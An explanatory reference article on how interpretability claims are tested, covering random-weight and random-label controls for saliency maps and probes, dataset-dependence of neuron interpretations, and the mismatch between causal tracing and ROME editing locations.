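# Routine sanity checks and new falsification tests in the review of AI-produced interpretability research

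## What counts as a routine check and what counts as a new test

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, rather than measure how good its outputs are. It is needed because developers design only the training process, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network picks up its capabilities during training, and in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms it learns.

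Several well-regarded explanations of mechanisms in AI models later failed a single decisive test. Some of those tests had already been published when the explanation came out, and a script could have run them. Others required a person to think of a way the explanation could be wrong that nobody had written down. This difference matters now that AI agents, like the system Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built in *Mechanist*, carry out whole interpretability studies from hypothesis to verification. A script can run known tests on every study, but someone has to spend time thinking of a new test.

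### What the claims are about

A neural network is a long calculation. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes in turning an input into an output, so they change with every input. The calculation runs in stages called *layers*, each of which works on the activations from the one before. Qwen3-4B, a small language model that Di Cicco (2026) studied in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, has 36 layers and passes 2,560 activations for each word fragment from one layer to the next.

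An interpretability claim is a statement about what some of the numbers inside a model represent or do. Examples are "the middle layers store facts about cities" and "the model can tell when somebody is testing it". Nobody can see what the numbers represent or do just by looking at them, so researchers use tools.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. High accuracy means that the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered linguistic properties about equally well whether or not the network's task required them.

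*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses a particular internal activation. A researcher replaces the activation with the one from another input and measures how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy replace those in a run on the capital of France. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched component matters for whatever distinguishes the two prompts. The swap cannot show whether the component matters for what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

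A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike most single neurons, has one meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

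### No answer key

In most of machine learning, checking a model is easy in principle because researchers can compare its answers with the correct ones in a dataset. They usually can't check a claim about a network's internals this way, because no person wrote the algorithm that training produced. They can do so for toy networks if they set the weights by hand or compile a known program into them, because they then have a true explanation to compare with. For the models that people actually use, they can only test an explanation with further experiments, and a wrong explanation can agree with many of those.

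*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that predicted social emotions. The standard statistics of the time were at fault. The AI counterpart uses the language model BERT with random weights. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted, to a nontrivial degree, whether the review was positive. Presumably the activations still differ from word to word, which is enough for the probe itself to learn which words indicate sentiment. A researcher who ran only the trained model would have had a respectable accuracy figure and a natural explanation for it.

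Intervening on the network gives only limited help. Large networks often contain several redundant pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible causal explanations can fit the same evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal language in the field, cites studies where validation scores were high but the true mechanism was still not identified. Research habits make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues complain that many methods are never compared with an obvious baseline such as random activations, and that researchers pay more attention to whether people can understand an explanation than to whether it matches the computation. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

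A reviewer therefore cannot look up whether a claim is true, but can work out how the result might have come about if the claim were false, and check whether that happened.

### Three kinds of test

A *failure hypothesis* is a specific guess about how a result could look right and still be wrong. Every test discussed here is based on one, but the tests differ in how much of the guess someone had already worked out.

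A *routine check* is a test whose procedure, ingredients and pass rule a person can write down before seeing the claim. The clearest example is running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights and comparing the scores. The score a method gets where there is nothing to find is its *null baseline*, and a result that barely beats it is weak evidence. Shuffling the labels works similarly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a label-shuffling control in its appendix, with ten permutations across three model seeds. On a task about parity (whether a count is odd or even), the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. The control did require a decision to shuffle whole sequences of labels rather than single ones, so it is nearly but not entirely free of choices.

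An *adapted check* is a known procedure with at least one ingredient that somebody must choose for the particular claim. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate internal states that go on to succeed from states that fail. Success rates vary with a state's position in the text, so a probe could score well by working out the position and predicting the average there. The paper adapts the standard random-label control to address this weakness. One version gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is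 guessing and 1 is perfect. Random-label controls were seven years old by then, but somebody had to think about this particular claim to see that position should be held fixed.

A *new test* is based on a failure hypothesis that did not appear in any earlier published test for that kind of claim. Someone has to think of that hypothesis before the test can appear on any list of checks.

"Routine", "adapted" and "new" are working terms for this reference, not standard terms in the field. A check is routine if its procedure was published before the claim came out and left nothing for a person to choose. It is adapted if the procedure was published by then but left something to choose. A test is new if no such procedure had been published and nobody had stated the guess behind it in an earlier test. The definitions use publication dates because nearly every good test looks obvious once somebody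 has run it, so its obviousness is poor evidence that anyone had thought of it before.

A guess counts as a failure hypothesis here only if it is specific enough to guide a test, though the threshold is somewhat loose. For example, a researcher who suspects that "the probe is picking up the multiple-choice layout" knows which dataset to build. "The probe might be picking up something else" is too vague, because it is true of every probe and doesn't suggest a next step. If guesses like that counted, a single one from years ago would turn every later test into an old one.

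### An invented example

Nobody ran the following study. It is an invention, with invented numbers, to show the sorting at work.

A team trains a probe to detect sentences about animals from a language model's activations at the main noun of each sentence. Half the sentences are about animals, so guessing would score 50%. The probe scores 90% on sentences it wasn't trained on, and the team concludes that the model represents the topic "animals".

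A reviewer runs the control that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Each noun gets a label by coin flip and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "horse" might be a 1 and "otter" a 0 throughout. Then the reviewer trains a second probe of the same design on these labels. Nothing about meaning connects the nouns with label 1, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which noun got what. Most nouns in the test sentences also occurred in training, memorising works, and the second probe scores 85%. (With a fresh coin flip for every sentence it would have scored about 50%, and the reviewer would have learned nothing about memorising.) Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*:

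selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels = 90 − 85 = 5 points

So at most 5 points of the probe's accuracy are evidence about animals as such, since it could have reached the rest by memorizing nouns. These numbers are realistic. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, one popular type of probe predicted parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy and random labels with 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points.

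This check is routine because the method was already published, assigning random labels to nouns requires no judgement about animals, and a laboratory can decide in advance how small a gap it will accept. The resulting number is still open to dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes worked on a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends partly on the activations and not only on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the control always gives it the same tag, which makes pure memorising the best strategy. A pipeline can run the subtraction automatically, but it would be a mistake to read the 5 as an exact quantity of knowledge about animals.

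A colleague wonders whether those 5 points come from sentence length, since the animal sentences came from a children's encyclopedia and the others from newspapers, which use longer sentences. The random-label control can't rule this out, because assigning labels by coin flip removes the link between label and length as well as the link between label and topic. A probe that detected only length could still beat its control comfortably. The colleague therefore collects a test set in which the animal sentences and the others have the same lengths, and runs the original probe on it. Accuracy falls to 85%, the same as the control.

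Building the length-matched set might take an afternoon, but the routine check would not have shown that length was the variable to match. If length had not come up in any published test of such probes, this is a new test.

### Real suspicions, and how they age

A real case from 2026 resembles the invented one. Several studies had trained probes to show *evaluation awareness*, a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, suspected that the probes were responding to layout, since test questions tend to come in rigid templates and ordinary requests do not. To check, Devbunova had another model rewrite real user requests as benchmark-style questions. A standard probe flagged 98.8% of genuine benchmark questions as tests, but it also flagged 94.5% of the rewritten requests. Rewriting requests in a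 formal academic tone, without the template, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than style. When Devbunova trained a probe on data that crossed format with purpose, the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. The usual probes were therefore poor evidence for evaluation awareness, though it may well exist.

By the definitions above, this looks like a new test, although it builds on earlier work. Devbunova credits that work with noticing that test prompts and benchmark formats occur together, but the existing datasets rarely separated the two.

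The check for length, by contrast, was routine in that study. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so Devbunova matched the two length distributions before training the standard probe. Di Cicco also treats length as a routine concern. Before Qwen3-4B writes any code, the probe in that study predicts whether the code will pass its tests, and it scores 0.881 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Prompt length alone scores 0.657, so the probe could have been relying partly on length. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation, the probe still scored 0.842. The colleague in the invented example would get no credit for originality in 2026. A test that is new for one claim becomes an adapted or routine check for later claims, so how a test is classified depends on the date.

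A good suspicion can also turn out to be wrong. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, whose activity seemed to track whether an answer was unfair to some social group. The authors suspected that the heads were tracking the answer's length. The correlations in the original data would have supported this hypothesis, but length and unfairness were so closely linked there that no correlation could separate them. The authors predicted that once the two varied separately, the heads' scores would correlate with length at more than 0.5 and hardly at all with unfairness. They then produced new answers that met this condition, and the results made them reject their hypothesis.

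## Random weights, random labels and fresh data, 2018 to 2021

In 2026, researchers ran random-weight and random-label controls almost as a formality, but these controls were once new. Some of the earliest came from work on image classifiers, where an explanation was usually a picture.

A *saliency map* is a picture the same size as the input image, in which the brightness of each pixel shows how much that pixel mattered to the classifier's answer. The simplest map is the gradient, which shows how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and by 2018 researchers had several methods that produced more attractive ones. *Guided Backpropagation*, for example, computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero as it goes, which often produces a clean outline of the bird.

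A clean outline is persuasive because a person would also point to the bird, but an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, draws a similar outline without any neural network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of an edge detector with saliency maps of the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. Their failure hypothesis was that a saliency method might work like an edge detector, producing maps that depend on the image and hardly at all on what the network has learned. Such maps would be useless for finding faults in the network. Nie and colleagues had already raised part of this suspicion, also in 2018, by arguing on theoretical grounds that Guided Backpropagation partly recovers the input image even when the weights are random.

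### Random weights

If a map depends on what the network learned, then destroying what the network learned should change the map. This is the idea of the *model parameter randomization test*. Its cascading version goes as follows:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again.
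3. Randomize the next layer down as well, recompute, and carry on until no trained weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

The layer-by-layer version randomizes a single layer and leaves all the others as trained, which shows which layers a map depends on.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomized its weights in 17 stages. They also used two smaller networks, each trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Their main similarity measure was Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. They computed it once with the signs of the pixel values and once without. For photographs they added two measures of visual structure: SSIM, which compares the maps patch by patch, and a correlation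 between histograms of edge directions. When they compared gradient maps with pure noise, every measure was within 0.002 of zero, so a high score indicated a resemblance.

The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which highlights coarse regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed because, on every network and dataset, its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's map by Guided Backpropagation's, also failed. In one example in the appendix, a network was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its Guided Backpropagation map is virtually indistinguishable from the one produced with completely random weights.

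*Integrated Gradients* was harder to judge. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. After several stages of randomization, a viewer could still make out the bird, and the unsigned measures were consistent with this. However, the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The multiplication explains the discrepancy, because an image is still visible after it is multiplied by random numbers.

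The paper also works out why edges can appear without any learning. Take a network with one 3×3 filter *w*, which slides over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Write *a*(*i*, *j*) = 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where it is negative. Then

gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) = Σ *a*(*i*+*k*, *j*+*l*) · *w*(*k*, *l*), summed over *k* and *l* from −1 to 1

The filter is the same everywhere, so the gradient can vary only where the surrounding pattern of ones and zeros varies. That pattern is constant across a patch of even sky and changes at the edge of a wing, so even a random filter picks out edges. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle might hold for deeper networks.

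### Random labels

In the *data randomization test*, the researcher instead shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 8, and trains a new network of the same design on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorizing the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of the properly trained network. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps would not explain anything about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

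Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially under this test. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still showed positive relevance over most of the digit, and a viewer might well have accepted one as an explanation.

Statisticians have used permutation tests since the 1930s. To find out whether a drug works, they shuffle the labels "drug" and "placebo" among the patients many times, recompute the difference between the groups each time, and count how often a shuffled difference is as large as the real one. Adebayo and colleagues based their method on tests of this kind. They took the label shuffling from a 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who had used it to show that deep networks can memorize random labels. Adebayo and colleagues added a guess about what saliency methods might be doing and used it to choose what to scramble.

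The saliency tests yield a similarity score, and in 2018 nobody had settled how low that score should be or how best to measure similarity. For the probability that a permutation test yields, statisticians have conventional thresholds.

### Disputes about the saliency tests

The first objection came before the paper had reached its final form. A workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had made the broader claim that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks, and it counted Integrated Gradients among the insensitive methods. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had both helped to invent Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* and attributed the result to how similarity was measured. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black.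 If the blank starting image is also black, Integrated Gradients gives each of those pixels a value of exactly zero, whatever the weights. The workshop paper had also ignored the signs of the values. Two lists of random positive numbers that share zeros in half their positions have a rank correlation above 0.8, so a score near 1 for MNIST was almost guaranteed.

When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. They claimed only that the experiment had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, not that the method was trustworthy. The final paper reports signed and unsigned correlations side by side and names only Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM as outright failures.

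Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned even those failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network responds to the digit, as a trained network should. The two maps may therefore agree because both are right. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the correct map differs from anything an untrained network would produce. One task combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. The Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but covered both objects when the network was random.

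Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, a slight weakness because Adebayo and colleagues had strongly warned against judging maps by eye. Still, an edge detector would have drawn the baboon's edges, and these maps left them out, so Guided Backpropagation evidently does depend on the trained weights in some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between saliency methods.

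Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomization test conflicted with another way of evaluating maps. They took the 30 regions of each image that a map rated highest, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. A better map should find regions whose removal lowers the score more. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this measure, though it did worse than either on the randomization test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring is an imperfect standard too, because it produces images unlike those the network normally sees. But they also found two problems with the randomization test.

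One of them is that noise scores well. The formula for SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If a method simply outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero, the factor is close to zero, and the method appears to be extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, so part of their good score may have nothing to do with what the network learned.

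The other problem is that the test randomizes layers from the top down. The lower layers keep their trained weights until the last stages, and whatever they respond to strongly will probably still dominate the output. In some architectures, skip connections also carry part of the signal around the randomized layer. The network therefore changes less than it seems to, and a faithful map should too. Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but that researchers should not use the score to rank the methods that pass.

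This does not fully vindicate Guided Backpropagation, because trained lower layers cannot explain why its maps persisted when Adebayo and colleagues replaced every weight in the network. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) had offered a theoretical reason why many methods of this family fail. As their modified signal travels back through the layers, it converges towards a pattern that no longer depends on the network's decision. Yet people have used the same methods successfully to detect spurious correlations, and *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) was still trying to explain both facts.

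Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. In one revision they average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that much of the noise cancels out. In the other they randomize the whole network at once and measure how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

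On the entropy version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. GradCAM, which had passed in 2018, ranked slightly below a purely random map in some settings. All ten methods changed at least somewhat under randomization, so the test rejects none of them if researchers follow Binder and colleagues and use it only as a yes-or-no check. If they use the score for more than that, the result depends on which version they picked.

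The test became standard anyway. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as an established metric, and *GNN-VIEW* (2026) ran it with five random seeds on a weather model. Researchers have since applied randomization to sparse autoencoders and to alignment search, a way of locating variables inside a network. The original suspicion also remains a good reason to run the test. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can look like the output of an edge detector, so the paper randomized every weight and compared the maps from before and after on 100 photographs. The selected regions overlapped by only 4%, which is good evidence that the method isn't just tracing edges.

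Other recent results show how easily an automatic verdict could go wrong. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map looks like a clear failure by cosine similarity, which stayed at 0.963 after full randomization, but a clear pass by the overlap between the top tenth of its patches before and after, which was 0.109, about what chance would give. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three layers of its network, and the maps from its own method hardly changed, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00. A script with a fixed threshold would reject the method. But by Binder and colleagues' argument, the maps might be faithfully showing the layers that were not randomized, so a careful reviewer would want to see the rest of the network randomized before deciding.

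### Random labels for probes

Hewitt and Liang brought random labels to probes in 2019 with the control task and the selectivity score. Their experiments used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the part-of-speech task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, with common tags drawn more often. In their other task, a probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The same method did not carry over directly, because the answer is a position in the sentence and sentences differ in length. They instead randomly assigned each word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

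| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Random-label accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

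On parts of speech, the linear probe is a tenth of a point less accurate than the large one and almost six times as selective. Dropout, the usual method for restraining a probe, lowered the large probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better. In the last row, the probe does slightly better on arbitrary rules than on grammar, so its score of 92.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The large probe also tended to mistakenly tag names like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, perhaps because it had the capacity to combine "ends in -s" with "is a name" on its own.

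The control also changed how Hewitt and Liang interpreted a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes predicted parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the linear probe here did too, scoring 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Perhaps the first layer makes words easier to identify, and the probe then memorizes each word's part of speech. The older control, a network with untrained weights, would have been misleading if used alone. A probe on that network scored 96.3%, close to the second layer's 96.6%, so the second layer seemed to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6, which suggests that its probe relied much more on recognizing words.

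### Fresh data for a neuron

A result can also pass every scrambling test and still hold only for the data that produced it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, came across this while trying to find out what single neurons in BERT respond to. The usual method is to run many sentences through the model and read the ones that activate a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and reported events such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters were pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

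Any one of these readings would have looked solid on its own, and the team's pilot experiments with a single dataset had suggested clear meanings for many neurons. To see how common the problem was, the team had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was a neuron's top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but only 14% of the random draws, so they were not just imagining the patterns. For random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, the figure was 82%. The samples are small (25 neurons and 33 directions), but they give no sign that single neurons are more likely than random directions to show a pattern. Across the four text collections in the study, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

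Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection occupies its own region, and a simple classifier can usually tell which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences on similar topics lie close together. The top ten sentences for almost any direction therefore come from a few neighbourhoods and share a theme, and both differ in another collection. Overeager annotators added to the effect. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. The most outlying 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations in that collection, but the illusion persisted when the team removed them.

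Some directions did keep the same meaning across collections. The team checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections at once for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce.

They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets. The choice of datasets matters, because confirming a neuron's meaning on a second dataset much like the first is a weak test. The two datasets drawn from Wikipedia had more steady trends in common than any other pair, at 10.9%, while the passages from Wikipedia and the sentences from novels shared 7.4%.

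## Locating a fact versus editing it, 2022 to 2025

Probes and lists of top-activating sentences only read a network's activations. Researchers seem to get better evidence when they change something inside a network and its behaviour changes as they predicted. By 2022 many were testing claims about where a model stores a concept or fact by editing the model there. Meng, Bau and colleagues did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) for facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They concluded that language models store such facts in their middle layers, and they rewrote individual facts there.

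### Causal tracing and ROME

Besides attention heads, each layer of these models has a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small two-layer network that processes the activations at each word separately. Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing* to find out which parts matter when a model recalls a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it goes as follows:

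1. Run the model on the prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token (a word or word fragment) put back the activation saved in step 1. Let the rest of the calculation continue from there.

The tracing effect is the amount of probability that the restored activation brings back:

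tracing effect = P(Seattle | noised subject, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noised subject)

A large effect means this one activation carries much of the information needed to produce the answer "Seattle". Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

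From this they hypothesized that when the model reaches the end of a name like "Space Needle", the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and attention in later layers copies it to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

To test the hypothesis they built an editing method, *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a lookup table. A vector *k*, the key, stands for the subject, and *Wk*, the value, contains what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, one needs a matrix that returns a new value *v*\* for the Space Needle's key *k*\*, and otherwise changes as little as possible. Meng and colleagues get *k*\* by averaging the activations for the name over 50 short random contexts, and they find *v*\* by searching for a vector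 that makes the model answer "Paris". Then they set

new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C* describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and it limits how much the edit changes other facts. If you multiply the new matrix by *k*\*, the denominator cancels and you get *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) = *v*\*, as intended. The change is called rank-one because it computes a single number from each incoming activation, multiplies one fixed vector, Λ, by that number, and adds the result to the output.

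ROME inserted new facts reliably and had little effect on similar subjects. Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 of the 21,919 records in CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any editing. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the facts equally reliably but reduced this last figure to 40.4%.

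Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. On average, edits made at the last token of the subject carried over best to rephrased prompts, with a peak at layer 18, in the same region that causal tracing had picked out. The results of two quite different experiments seemed to agree, and they concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

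### The comparison fact by fact

Causal tracing effects and editing success can peak at the same layer on average even if tracing doesn't predict where each fact can be edited. In an invented example, tracing locates seven of ten facts at layer 6 and three at layer 18, and edits at layer 6 succeed for all ten. The average tracing effect is highest at layer 6, and edits work best there too. Yet the three facts located at layer 18 are just as easy to rewrite at layer 6, so knowing their location doesn't help in choosing where to edit them.

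Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked for this in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They started from about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, because tracing can't locate a fact the model hasn't stored. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs at each layer, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time and taking the largest effect over all tokens. They scored the effect as the fraction of the probability lost to noise that the restoration recovered. In one of their examples, "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring an activation that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5.

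They also edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored every edit by how far it raised the probability *p* of the false answer, relative to the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

Causal tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. Some were at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if editing works best where the fact is.

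Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and asked how much of the variation in rewrite scores each piece of information could explain:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once you know which layer ROME edited, the tracing effect adds a tenth of a percentage point.

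ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation between facts for the tracing effect to predict. Much of the 0.947 presumably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. Results were similar on measures with more room to vary. When the score was based on rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 0.279 of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 0.001, and the two together explained 0.303. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, adding the tracing effect raised the share of variance explained in the original rewrite score from 0.756 to 0.758.

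Another possibility is that GPT-J spreads each fact over so many layers that any edit hits part of it. Hase and colleagues therefore looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The tracing effect still added only 0.002. They got the same overall result with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and with a different way of locating facts, which involves setting activations to zero and measuring how much less likely the right answer becomes.

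### Four other editing problems

Perhaps the location of a fact matters for some other kind of edit. Replacing a fact might work anywhere, for example, while erasing it might require finding it first. Hase and colleagues rewrote the editing problem in four ways. One of their prompts is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". In the original problem, the edit should make the model answer "Sweden". The alternatives were:

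- *Tracing Reversal*: make the model give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- *Fact Erasure*: make "Spain" less likely.
- *Fact Amplification*: make "Spain" even more likely than it already is.
- *Fact Forcing*: add noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and change the weights so that the model answers "Spain" anyway.

They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT (which spreads its edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of one or five layers. In the first three problems, the tracing effect never added more than about 1.5 percentage points to the variance explained by the choice of layer. For erasure, where one might have expected it to add the most, it added no more than 0.3 points.

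With Fact Forcing, a weak link between the tracing effect and edit success reappeared. Adding the tracing effect raised the share of variance explained from 0.634 to 0.666 for fine-tuning of five layers and from 0.697 to 0.724 for one layer, but by less than 0.01 for ROME and MEMIT. Hase and colleagues think the link appears because Fact Forcing is the only one of these problems that uses the noisy input. Causal tracing and Fact Forcing are both ways to get "Spain" out of a model when noise obscures the subject, the first by restoring activations and the second by changing weights. The other differences between the problems can't explain the link, because it made little difference which answer the edit targeted or whether it raised or lowered that answer's probability.

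Even here, always editing an early or middle layer would force a fact more effectively than choosing the layer from the tracing results. A model that answers correctly when the subject is unreadable also has little practical use.

### The inventive step, and what the result leaves standing

Meng and colleagues had already introduced causal tracing, ROME and CounterFact, edited GPT-J, and compared editing with tracing across layers. Hase and colleagues therefore did not need new tools, and their central calculation is an ordinary correlation.

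They asked whether tracing and editing agree for each individual fact, and whether an edit works just as well at a layer where tracing does not find the fact. Many earlier studies had located a concept, edited the model there, and taken the edit's success as confirmation of the location. But a successful edit confirms the location only if the edit would have failed or worked less well elsewhere. Comparing averages across facts doesn't settle this, because the layers that are best to edit on average may be best regardless of where a fact is stored.

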